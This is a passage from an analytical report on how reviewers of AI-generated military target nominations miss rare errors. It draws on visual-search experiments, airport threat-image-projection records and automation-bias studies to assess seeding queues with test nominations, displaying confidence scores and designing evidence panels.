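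The other ten volunteers in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and these corrections cut their misses of rare tools from 27 per cent to 10 per cent. Many of the misses were therefore slips, in which people noticed the tool but had already answered. The task was fast, with answers taking under three seconds on average. In later experiments with realistic luggage X-rays, letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect, and Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that other researchers could not replicate the result. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a nomination is unlikely to approve it by a slip of the hand. One who approves a nomination every few seconds might, and a short period for withdrawing approvals would add only that much delay.

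Forcing people to slow down has helped surprisingly little. When Wolfe's group issued "speeding tickets" for very fast answers, miss rates stayed relatively high. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that volunteers may have waited before starting to search, been distracted by watching the time, or had too little extra time. An enforced delay can prevent hasty answers in very simple searches, but Chen and Howe report that longer compulsory search times did not reduce misses in hard ones.

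More elaborate ways of making people search thoroughly have also failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. Researchers used eye trackers to show people which parts of the display they hadn't looked at yet, but this neither made them search more thoroughly nor reduced the prevalence effect. Showing one half of the items before the other didn't help either.

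Yet people who choose to take longer do find more. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students on a search for a letter T that appeared in 10 per cent of displays. The longer a student took to decide that no T was present, the more accurate that student tended to be (a correlation of 0.79). People who choose to keep looking are using the time to gather evidence, which people forced to wait by the software may not do. For the same reason, a compulsory pause before the approve button becomes active could easily have no effect on target review. *Errors in visual search* suggests that almost random misses of clearly visible targets will be hard to reduce without more time and attention, and a timer does not ensure attention.

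Peltier and Becker propose selecting better searchers. Five measures, including visual memory and performance when targets were common, together accounted for more than half of the variation in how well students found rare targets. Performance with common targets was an especially good predictor, with a correlation of 0.67. An armed force could therefore learn something about a candidate from a short test with many false nominations, whereas a realistic test would need thousands of cases because false nominations would be rare. It would first have to check that the result, which comes from searching for letters, also holds for judging nominations.

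Wolfe's group also had little success with adding a second searcher. When one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too, and the pair's miss rate was no lower than that of its better member. Becker and colleagues mention other work in which a second reader did reduce the tendency to miss rare targets, so the evidence is mixed. They also describe an experiment in which filming people improved their detection overall, which is mildly encouraging for audits, but did not narrow the gap between rare and common targets.

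Experimenters did abolish the prevalence effect with one method, asking people which item most resembled the target rather than whether a target was present. People often picked the real target, even when targets were rare. But this question makes people pick an item on every trial, and when other experimenters then asked whether the chosen item was a target, the prevalence effect came back. In target review, an interface could ask "what is the strongest reason to doubt this nomination?" and get useful answers from reviewers who then approve the nomination anyway. Sending those answers to someone else might be worth trying, though that person would have a lot more to read.

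### Bursts of frequent targets

According to Peltier and Becker, bursts of frequent targets with feedback were the only cure in the 2007 series that increased detection of rare targets. Chen and Howe also credit decoys from the same category. In the burst experiment, volunteers searched X-rayed luggage for weapons. They first did 300 training trials, half of them with a target, and then 1,000 trials at 2 per cent prevalence without feedback. Among these, the experimenters inserted ten blocks of 40 trials in which half the bags contained a target and volunteers learned whether they had been right. Volunteers missed no more targets in the 2 per cent trials than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, so their sensitivity stayed about the same.

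Trained screeners did better. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested US transportation security officers, who screen passengers' bags. According to the science writer Karen Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, banned objects were scarce in the first three sets of bags, plentiful in the fourth, and scarce again in the last. Officers detected more in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the last. According to Chen and Howe, both their criterion and their sensitivity improved, and a study of laboratory staff who screen cell samples for cervical cancer had the same result.

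Chen and Howe think the results differ because rarity reduces sensitivity on only some tasks, and a burst can only restore sensitivity that rarity has reduced. Nobody has measured whether rare errors reduce the sensitivity of target reviewers. Such a reduction seems likely if reviewers stop opening the source imagery, and bursts could then help them distinguish correct recommendations from wrong ones instead of just making them reject more.

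Chen and Howe cite experiments in which the effect wore off over a few dozen trials. If how long it lasts depends on the number of cases, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each nomination would need a new burst about every three hours, and one who spends ten seconds would need one every few minutes. The 2007 schedule also added 400 trials to every 1,000 real ones. In the earlier queue, that would add about 33 reviewer-hours a day to the existing 83.

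An armed force could run bursts as drills on a separate system, which would give reviewers concentrated practice and feedback with no risk of a seeded nomination leading to a strike. However, reviewers would know that errors were artificially common in the drills. Caruso and colleagues suggest that bursts work because they are the only trials with feedback, so people use them to judge how common targets are in general. Reviewers might not draw that conclusion from a drill.

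### Scattering seeds through the queue

Becker and colleagues tested whether seeds would work if they appeared one at a time among the real trials, as they do in airports. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among similar-looking Ls. Each student did one block of 250 trials, 10 per cent of which contained a T, and another block with 50 extra trials. For half the students, the extra trials came in a single burst. For the rest, they were seeds that all contained a T and were scattered at random. After each extra trial, the software showed the correct answer for three seconds. Both arrangements improved detection in the real trials by about the same amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. Students took about 8 per cent longer to decide that a T was absent, averaging 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

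In the next experiment, which has the clearest lesson for a testing cell, another 160 students looked for two rare targets at once, a T and an O. Becker and colleagues varied how many of the 50 seeds were of each kind. The more often a target appeared among the seeds, the more students improved at finding it. When every seed was the same letter, students improved only at finding that letter, even though they were searching the same displays for both and taking longer over them.

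Eye tracking in a third experiment, with 32 students, helps to explain this. With seeds, students found 75.6 per cent of the real targets, up from 68.0 per cent. They looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequent seed, so they less often failed to look at the target. They didn't inspect more items before giving up, and they were no better at recognising a target when they looked at it. A reviewer who has met many seeded friendly vehicles might go straight to a vehicle's markings, which wouldn't help with a convoy whose passengers are civilians.

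In a fourth experiment, half of the 81 students received feedback on seeds, while the others could not tell seeds from real trials. The frequent seed improved detection in both groups. The infrequent seed improved it only in the group that received feedback, and only slightly. Without feedback, people learn nothing from the seeds they miss, which are presumably the ones they most need to learn from.

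Becker and colleagues tentatively read their results as a gain in sensitivity, since detection rose and false alarms didn't. But they acknowledge that their tasks produced too few false alarms to measure sensitivity properly. If students wrongly reported a target on 1 per cent of displays without one, the bell-curve formulas imply that a criterion shift alone could raise detection from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent while raising false alarms only to about 1.8 per cent. Over 120 displays without a target, that is about one extra false alarm per student. The eye-tracking results do suggest that students did something better than shift their criterion, at least for shapes as distinct as a T and an O. Where correct and false nominations look alike, the same shift would cause many more false rejections.

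Seeded errors may not need to be exact copies of real ones. In the 2007 burst experiment, detection improved even though the guns and knives in the practice bags were different from those in the real trials. Becker and colleagues leave open whether a varied set of weapons would make people better at finding weapons in general. For target review, it would be sensible to build seeds from past false nominations, vary them widely, and hold back some kinds of error to test whether the benefit extends to them, since seeds can't include a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

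### Seeding against double reading

A commander with a fixed number of staff might have to choose between seeding the queue and giving every nomination to two people. Chen and Howe compared these two arrangements using letters and blurred discs. Each of their two experiments had 34 participants. Fourteen did the initial searching, 13 of them under both arrangements, and the other 20 were second-stage readers, who under seeding checked the targets that searchers had reported. A harmless lookalike appeared in 4 per cent of the real images, separate from those with targets.

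Under seeding, each searcher saw half as many real images as under double reading, and viewing seeds took up most of the time saved. Raising prevalence from 4 to 44 per cent takes about 71 seeds per 100 real images. Chen and Howe told searchers about the seeds and their purpose, because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists. They gave feedback only on the seeds. These choices make the experiment a fairly realistic model of an open seeding programme. The seeds looked exactly like real targets, so searchers couldn't discount them.

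Chen and Howe repeatedly resampled their data and counted how often each arrangement had the higher value. The table gives the odds that seeding has the higher value.

| Measure | Letters | Blurred discs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of targets found | 9.1 to 1 | 8.9 to 1 |
| False alarms | 6.0 to 1 | over 1,000 to 1 |
| Sensitivity (d') | 3.2 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |
| Readiness to report a target | 11.4 to 1 | 11.4 to 1 |

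The usual standard of statistical significance requires odds of at least 19 to 1. Only the increase in false alarms for the discs meets it, so even the improvement in detection is uncertain. With so few searchers, the experiments could also have missed a modest gain in sensitivity, so they are better evidence that seeding increases false alarms than that it has no benefit.

The contrast between the letters and the discs is still plausible. People rarely mistook the background for a letter, so being readier to report one added few false alarms. The discs were easy to confuse with the noise around them, and false alarms rose to about 20 per cent. Chen and Howe conclude that seeds may help where people can readily recognise a target but probably won't otherwise. Some false nominations, such as a building with a red cross on its roof, are easy to recognise, like the letters. Others, such as a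 captured tank in allied hands, are harder to recognise, more like the discs.

Chen and Howe's participants had no training in reading mammograms. Chen and Howe argue that there is no particular reason to expect professionals to benefit more, because radiologists' false-alarm rates can also be around 20 per cent. Newly trained airport screeners did improve in sensitivity, which is some reason to doubt this, although they saw the seeded targets in a burst rather than steadily.

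The timings allow a rough comparison between seeding and using two readers, assuming that searchers found nearly all the targets. In the letter experiment, seeds slowed "absent" decisions, and 100 real images took about 46 minutes to search with seeds and 44 with two readers. In the disc experiment, "absent" decisions took 15 seconds with or without seeds, and searchers with seeds reported targets faster. There, 100 real images took about 36 minutes with seeds and 51 with two readers.

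A saving of that size would be useful in target review, but following up false alarms could take up most of it. Double review of the earlier queue of 1,000 nominations takes 167 reviewer-hours a day, and a proportional saving would be about 49 hours. If false rejections rose from 7 to 20 per cent, roughly as they did for the discs, reviewers would wrongly reject about 130 more nominations. At 20 minutes each, following these up would take 43 hours and delay those sound nominations.

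## Airport records on seeded threats, and what seeding a target queue would require

Since the 1990s, airports have shown seeded threats to professional screeners working live passenger queues. Their records cover far more people and cases than the laboratory experiments. The idea of seeding predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

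### How threat image projection works

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes how a European airport seeded threats into X-ray images of bags. The airport had a library of about 1,000 threat images for each of its two types of X-ray machine. At least 60 per cent showed home-made bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. Each item appeared in four images taken from different angles, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. The software projected a threat into 2.9 per cent of bags, in a random position. Airports generally use rates between 1 and 4 per cent.

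A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button, and the software immediately showed whether the item was fictional. If it was, the software removed it and the screener examined the same bag again. If it wasn't, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosive. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that a message also appears after a set time if a screener misses a fictional item.

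The software records each hit or miss, and airports often add up the results over six months. European Union rules attach consequences to the score. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray machine. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

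In a second method, the software shows a complete stored image of a bag containing a threat. Staff can check these images in advance and discard the implausible ones. They can also insert stored images of harmless bags to measure false alarms. But the method works only where screeners can't see the actual bag and notice that it doesn't match.

### Seeds that screeners could recognise or switch off

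In the early years of TIP, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had trouble keeping screeners from recognising the seeds. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002), early versions projected threats at set intervals, so screeners could time them. Some threats appeared when there was no bag in the machine, and others were larger than the bag.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999) found that operators also tampered with the settings. Airline or screening company staff had unauthorised access to the TIP settings at three of the first seven airports the auditors visited, and at two of the next five. At one airport, operators had raised the rate from one threat in 50 bags to one in three and removed the random variation, which would have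 let them predict the next threat. The auditors reported this, but when they returned, nobody had changed the password and someone had disabled TIP on one machine. They advised the FAA not to rely on any TIP data until proper controls had been working for some time.

Many of the images still look wrong. In 2022 Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from a European airport for visual flaws (artifacts). In 17 per cent of the images, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. In 15 per cent, it was badly aligned with the objects around it. The screeners also judged 26 per cent unrealistic because nobody would hide a weapon that way, for example by laying a gun on top of a small purse.

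Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, then tested whether artifacts make threats easier to find. They had 83 other screeners search the same images, mixed with harmless ones. Threats that seemed to pass through objects were no easier to find. Screeners found badly aligned threats about 6.5 percentage points more often, perhaps because an object at an odd angle draws attention before the screener has identified it. The airport's screeners missed 11.7 per cent of TIP threats, and the statistical model implies that they would have missed about 12.8 per cent if every threat had been well aligned.

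The 2025 study gives two figures for the share of images with artifacts, about one in six and 24 per cent. Both come from the 2022 ratings, so artifacts didn't become rarer between the two studies. The first figure is the share for each of the two kinds of artifact, and the second is the share of images with at least one kind, since some have both. Adding images with implausible hiding places brings the share of unrealistic images to 34 per cent.

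Bags with simple contents distorted the scores more than artifacts did. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded those bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A smuggler would probably choose a cluttered bag, so an airport that projects many of its threats onto trays of loose items will get inflated scores.

### How many seeds make a reliable score

Luck affects a screener's score, because some screeners happen to get easier images. Buser and colleagues measured how much, using 1,199,838 TIP events from 728 screeners over four years. They split each screener's results in two and used the agreement between the halves to estimate reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. The number of events needed to reach reliability r is proportional to r/(1 − r), which rises steeply as r approaches 1.

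| Reliability | Suitable use | TIP events per screener (average, with range over eight half-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups, or a first indication | 125 (93–189) |
| 0.8 | Decisions about individuals, such as retraining | 214 (159–324) |
| 0.9 | Ideal for decisions about individuals | 481 (357–728) |

The number of threats a screener had to see for a reliable score rose over the four years because scores bunched near the top, leaving fewer differences between screeners to measure. In the last half-year, more than half of the screeners had seen too few threats for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, and none had seen enough for 0.9. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent.

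In the earlier queue, with 100 seeds added to 1,000 nominations a day, a reviewer who spends five minutes on each case sees about nine seeds in an eight-hour shift. Reaching 214 seeds would take about 25 shifts, or about 77 shifts at the European airport's seed rate. A score based on one five-day week in this queue would have a reliability of about 0.45, which is too low to justify disciplining anyone. These estimates assume that target reviewers differ from one another about as much as screeners do, an assumption that needs checking before anyone relies on it.

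TIP scores also count only hits, so a screener can raise the score by treating more bags as suspicious. Buser and colleagues could not calculate a false alarm rate because the system kept only total counts of other rejected bags, many of which broke rules on items such as liquids. A target reviewer scored the same way could earn an excellent score by rejecting nearly every recommendation.

### TIP scores and covert tests

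In a covert test, someone working for the airport tries to get a real prohibited item past the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' TIP scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which screeners found the item 79 per cent of the time. A TIP score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of finding the item by nearly half, roughly the difference between 79 and 85 per cent. The difficulty of the test mattered much more, with the odds of finding the item in the hardest tests about an eighth of those in the easiest.

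Hit rates were higher on TIP than in covert tests, so a screener who catches 90 per cent of fictional threats will probably catch a smaller share of real ones. Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison that found a moderate correlation (0.31) in one dataset and none in another. Their own result comes from one airport, but it is good evidence that TIP can distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones.

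US records are less useful for this purpose. The Inspector General's 2002 letter describes a small FAA study in Reno, Nevada, that compared TIP scores with screeners' success with physical test objects, but a screening company had collected the scores well before the physical tests. The letter also reports that the FAA's covert testing unit, the Red Team, found high failure rates throughout its existence, which ended after the attacks of September 2001. Those rates aren't a fair test of TIP either, because the Red Team also tested procedures that don't involve X-ray images.

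Covert tests from before and after TIP was introduced are also hard to compare. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2001), US screeners missed 13 per cent of the FAA's test objects in 1978 and 20 per cent in 1987, but the FAA has treated the results as sensitive since 1997. The tests also differed in difficulty. FAA field inspectors had to place a simulated bomb where it was easy to see in an uncluttered bag, while the Red Team hid its devices among other items.

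### Does seeding help screeners find real threats?

None of these records isolates the effect of TIP on finding real threats. All the screeners Buser and colleagues studied worked with TIP, so the link between the two kinds of score supports TIP as a measurement but does not show whether TIP made anyone more alert. Average TIP scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues point out that experience, training, better recruitment or growing familiarity with the images could explain the rise.

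*Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes a trial the FAA planned with a scanner that automatically searches for explosives. When the CTX 5000 raises an alarm, it outlines the suspicious object, and the screener decides whether the threat is real. This resembles target review more closely than ordinary baggage screening does, because the person is judging a machine's output. But nearly all of the scanner's alarms are false, so its users may learn to dismiss them, whereas users of an accurate targeting system may learn to agree with it.

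Cormier and Fobes expected to recruit 10 to 15 newly trained screeners. The screeners would first work without TIP for at least eight hours and take a test of 30 stored alarms, half of them real. They would then work for about two weeks with roughly five seeds a day and take a second test. Cormier and Fobes also planned to check whether TIP slowed decisions or delayed bags, whether artifacts were visible, and whether screeners remembered an image after three weeks.

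The plan has no comparison group working without TIP, so any improvement in scores could have come from two more weeks of practice. The minimum standard for success was a second score roughly equal to the first, which screeners might have reached without any seeds. A trial like this could have exposed practical problems with TIP, but it couldn't have shown that seeding improves detection.

A better trial would randomly vary the seed rate between checkpoints or weeks and use covert tests to measure the result. It would have to be large. If TIP raised the success rate in covert tests from 79 to 85 per cent, then by a standard calculation the trial would need about 640 covert tests with TIP and 640 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The European airport's four years of records contained slightly fewer tests than those two groups combined.

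The case for seeding as a stimulus therefore rests mainly on the laboratory experiments and the bursts of frequent targets given to newly trained screeners. Training away from the queue may also be effective. *The Impact of Image Based Factors and Training on Threat Detection Performance*, by Schwaninger, Bolfing and colleagues, reports a computer test of 200 screeners at five European sites. Hours of computer-based training correlated strongly with sensitivity (0.63), although keener screeners may have trained more.

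### Keeping seeds away from weapons and intelligence files

Applying threat image projection (TIP) to target review is an inference from airport screening, where a missed seed has milder consequences. A screener who misses a fictional gun sees a message, whereas a reviewer who misses a seeded false nomination has approved an attack on, for example, an ambulance.

The software could check approved nominations against a list of seeds and block any that match, but a seed would get through if the list were out of date or nobody had loaded it, as happened with the no-strike list before the Kunduz hospital strike. It would be safer for the weapons system to accept only nominations that carry a release code, and for the software never to issue codes for seeds. If the code system failed, real strikes would be delayed, but seeds would still be blocked.

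Codes would not stop a reviewer from reading a seed's coordinates to someone over a voice link. The testing cell would therefore need someone to watch each seed while it is live, with the authority to stop any action based on it. The FAA's password problem would also be more serious here, because anyone who could edit the labels might relabel a seed as a real nomination or hide a real one by marking it as a test. Two people should have to approve any change, and auditors outside the unit should receive the record of changes.

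Seeds could also contaminate intelligence files. If a seed describes a clinic as a militia headquarters and an analyst elsewhere copies the claim, a reviewer might find the copy months later and mistake it for independent corroboration of a real nomination. Software that learns from reviewers' decisions could also learn the false claim. The testing cell should keep seeds in a separate database that other systems cannot read, and search other files for copies after each seed has ended.

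A careful reviewer might respond to a seed by consulting another intelligence cell or requesting a drone, which would spread the false claim and take resources from real work. To prevent this, the software could intercept the request, reveal the seed and credit the reviewer for doubting it, much as TIP removes the fictional item before anyone searches the bag. The testing cell would not learn whether the reviewer would eventually have rejected the nomination, but that seems a small loss.

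### Building false nominations that look real

The two airport methods suggest two ways to make a seed. The testing cell could alter a live nomination, for example by swapping the picture of an army lorry for one of an ambulance. After the test, the cell would restore the original and the reviewer would check it again, but any false detail left behind could affect a real strike. Alternatively, the cell could build a complete case from a past false nomination. This looks clearly safer for targeting, because it keeps test material apart from live material and lets experts check each case beforehand. Reviewers are also less likely than some screeners to notice a mismatch, because they usually can't see the place for themselves.

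Reviewers could still recognise some seeds. An old satellite image might show the wrong season, a live camera feed might not match the stored pictures, or there might be no recent reports about the area. If reviewers recognise a quarter of the seeds and reject all of those, an overall catch rate of 80 per cent means they caught only about 73 per cent of the rest.

To check for this problem, Cormier and Fobes planned to compare screeners' responses to stored false alarms with their responses to naturally occurring ones. A testing cell could seed nominations known to be correct alongside the false ones. If reviewers reject the correct ones much more often than similar live nominations, something is probably revealing which cases are stored. Seeding correct nominations would also measure false rejections, which TIP scores leave out. Adding 50 a day would take about four reviewer-hours.

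Since practice with one kind of rare target may not help with another, the library needs several kinds of error:

- a friendly vehicle that resembles an enemy one
- a hospital or other protected building
- a journalist whose movements look like a courier's
- a house that fighters have left and a family has moved into
- a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight

Reviewers must be able to find each seeded error from the information available to them. If nobody could catch a seed, reviewers would only learn that checking is pointless. The cell should also deliberately vary how hard the errors are to find. In a sample of 16,329 TIP events, Schwaninger and colleagues found that a threat's orientation and the objects covering it had the clearest effects on detection. In a nomination, the equivalent might be whether the contrary evidence is on the first screen or in a file the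 reviewer has to open.

The same researchers suspected that cancelled projections kept some bags, such as small ones, out of the TIP sample. A testing cell could create a similar gap if it made mostly vehicle seeds, which are easier to build than convincing seeds about people.

An airport can project one gun into many different bags, but a complete nomination looks the same every time, so the cell would need enough cases to avoid showing a reviewer the same one twice. A reviewer who sees nine seeds a shift would see about 1,050 in 120 shifts, and avoiding repeats over that period would require a library of roughly that size. If each case takes two analyst-hours to build, which is only a guess, the library would take about 2,100 hours. At the airport's lower seed rate, it would need about 330 cases and take 670 hours.

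### Feedback and real errors mistaken for tests

Immediate feedback shows reviewers what they missed, but it can also mislead them. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume that a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no fictional item. A target reviewer might likewise reject a doubtful nomination, learn that it was not a test, and then approve it. To prevent this, the software should lock the decision before giving feedback, and someone else should follow up on the nomination.

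If a message appears after every missed seed, a reviewer who approves a nomination and sees no message may also feel that the system has confirmed the decision. The lack of a message means only that the testing cell did not plant the nomination. Some reviewers might start to approve quickly and rely on the messages to alert them to mistakes. Holding all feedback until the end of the shift would weaken this habit, but reviewers would learn more slowly from each miss. An armed force could try both arrangements in an exercise before choosing one.

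Reviewers may also wonder whether an error is real or seeded, as in the headline of Route Fifty's news story about the FAA's introduction of TIP, *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). A reviewer who mistakes a real error for a seed will still reject the nomination, which prevents that strike. But if nobody reports the error, nobody will find out why the software made it, and the software may nominate many more people or buildings for the same reason. After every rejection of a live nomination, the software should therefore display a notice that it was not a test and prompt the reviewer to describe the problem.

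### Seed rate and tests from outside the queue

Airport records don't show which seed rate is best. Cormier and Fobes intended to look for a practical rate that worked, since they could not test a wide range. In the earlier queue, 100 seeds a day make up about 9 per cent of cases, more than twice the usual maximum at airports. The testing cell could start at 3 per cent, which would take only about 31 seeds and 2.6 reviewer-hours a day, and raise the rate if reviewers kept missing seeds.

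The 1999 auditors found one scanner set to show a threat every eight bags, give or take two, and warned that operators could learn to anticipate such a pattern. In a target queue, a seed should have the same small chance of appearing after every live nomination, so that reviewers can't predict the next one by counting cases.

Seeds may also delay urgent nominations. The testing cell could pause seeding whenever an urgent nomination is waiting, but reviewers would soon learn that they aren't tested at those times. Seeding at a lower rate then would be a compromise. Where reviewers have only seconds to decide, as in missile defence, seeding should stay in the simulator.

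Seeds test only what happens at the reviewer's screen. The Inspector General concluded in 2002 that TIP was no substitute for covert tests with realistic physical objects, and an armed force would need similar tests. On a training range, a separate team could disguise a friendly vehicle, let the sensors and software nominate it unprompted, and see whether anyone in the approval chain objects. Such tests would be slow and expensive, so there would be few of them, but they would show whether reviewers who do well on seeds also catch errors that the software makes on its own. If the airport pattern holds, stronger reviewers will score higher on seeds, but their scores will overstate how many real errors they catch.

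## Experiments on displayed confidence, displayed evidence and deliberate friction

Unlike seeding, which changes which cases reach the reviewer, interface measures change how each case is reviewed on screen. The software can display its confidence level, show its evidence, or require the reviewer to do something before approving. Researchers have tested these measures on volunteers and doctors in tasks involving meals, mazes, heart sounds and mammograms. In the volunteer experiments, the machine's advice was typically wrong in a sixth to a quarter of cases, far more often than armed forces would accept from a targeting system. The volunteers could also usually work out the right answer from the information shown, which a target reviewer often can't.

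### Confidence scores and calibration

A confidence score is the software's estimate of the chance that it is right. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that about 90 of every 100 nominations marked 90 per cent are correct. If only 70 are correct, the software is overconfident, and a reviewer who believes the score will expect 10 false nominations where there are 30.

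Confidence scores have to separate doubtful nominations from reliable ones, as well as be calibrated. Software that is right 99 per cent of the time and marks every nomination 99 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show the reviewer which nominations to check most closely.

Suppose they do. In the earlier queue of 1,000 nominations, 10 of them false, the software marks 200 nominations at 96 per cent and 800 at 99.75 per cent, and both figures are calibrated. About 8 of the false nominations are then among the 200. Reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of the 200 and three minutes 45 seconds on each of the 800, which takes the same 83 reviewer-hours as spending five minutes on every nomination. If more time brings in more independent evidence, and reviewers still wrongly reject 7 per cent of correct nominations, the expected number of missed false nominations falls from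 3 to about 1.5.

If the scores are misleading and 8 of the 10 false nominations are in the high-confidence group, the same schedule gives about 3.4 misses, only slightly worse than ignoring the scores. The greater danger is that reviewers skim the high-confidence nominations because of the 99.75 per cent figure. If they look at only one of the four pieces of evidence for each of these, expected misses rise to about 5.6.

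An armed force therefore needs to know whether its scores are calibrated before it shows them to anyone. By a standard calculation, distinguishing software that is right 99 per cent of the time from software that is right 97 per cent of the time takes about 290 nominations whose true status is known. Establishing the status of that many nominations is a lot of work for one score band in one theatre, and the result may not hold in the next. Accuracy can fall far short of what users believe, as it did with the US Air Force algorithm mentioned earlier.

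Limited experimental evidence supports showing confidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias tends to be stronger when users get no confidence information for individual cases. The same review found more bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis. In military displays that combine a confidence score with a recommendation to strike, the score should therefore reduce bias, while the recommendation should increase it.

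A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues included a test of displayed confidence. People recruited online looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which was right for three-quarters of the meals, suggested a replacement and explained it. In one version, the display also showed the AI's confidence as a percentage when that confidence was low. People who saw the percentage did not do significantly better than people who saw only the suggestion and explanation.

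Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on generative AI and lists first-person expressions of uncertainty among the things that help reduce overreliance. A targeting display could say "I'm not sure this vehicle is military" instead of showing 71 per cent, but a result from chatbots may not hold for a reviewer with hundreds of nominations to read. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, warn that some measures against overreliance make it worse because they imply that the AI is better calibrated to the user's task than it is. A confidence score with a decimal point could easily have this effect.

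### When the machine is wrong and gives no sign of doubt

Displayed confidence helps least when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer. In a classic aviation experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1992), recounted by Jovchevski and colleagues, pilots faced a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that recommended shutting down the engine that wasn't burning. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made the same mistake. Displaying the contrary evidence was therefore not enough to prevent the error.

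Doctors make similar errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with a suggested rating from an AI system. Jovchevski and colleagues report that wrong suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and that the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the experiment had no readings without AI, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have done alone.

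Experienced reviewers may still be at risk. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a later study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that Dratsch proposed showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Showing the probability would help only in cases where it indicated some uncertainty.

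A separate mammography study suggests why readers miss cancers that an AI fails to flag. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when the AI wrongly gave no sign of cancer, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 to 39 per cent. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at the relevant areas less often and for less time. The misses were therefore partly due to readers looking less, which is closer to complacency than to weighing the evidence badly.

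A targeting display could avoid this kind of gap in information about protected sites by showing when the no-strike list was last loaded, the number of sites on it and the distance to the nearest one. A reviewer who reads "list not loaded" has a reason to stop, and reading the line takes a second or two.

### Whether checking is cheaper than redoing the judgement

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people weigh effort against benefits when they choose, not always consciously, between accepting an AI's advice, checking it and doing the task themselves. On this theory, an explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will just accept the advice.

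They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze with advice from a simulated AI. In the first experiment, one in five of the AI's suggestions was wrong. Half of the participants saw only the suggested exit. The others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route crossed a wall.

The highlighted route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, and no clear difference in 25 by 25 mazes. In 50 by 50 mazes, which were tedious to solve unaided, people with the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall.

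The form of the explanation also mattered. In the second experiment, some people received the same route as written directions ("left, left, up") beside the maze. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the route highlighted, and did no better than people who had no explanation. The written directions contained all the information needed to catch the error, but they were tedious to follow.

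Another experiment varied the money people could earn for a correct answer, and overreliance fell as the reward rose. This fits the theory, and it means a display has to be judged together with what the organisation rewards. If a unit praises reviewers for clearing the queue and never asks about accuracy, they will probably use the same evidence panel less.

Unlike an explanation of a targeting recommendation, the maze explanation is complete, because a route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall must be right. Suppose software nominates a house after six hours of drone video and shows the reviewer three clips of armed men going in. The reviewer can check the clips in a minute instead of watching the whole video. But the clips can be genuine and the nomination still wrong, because they leave out a family that went in during the fourth hour.

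An evidence display for targeting should therefore make specific errors visible, as a wall does in a maze. It could show the age of each image, the last sighting of a civilian, the nearest protected site, and which of the claimed sources share a sensor. A paragraph explaining why the vehicle's signature matches an enemy tank is more like the written directions. It is slow to check, and it might be entirely accurate even if allied forces have captured the tank and are now using it.

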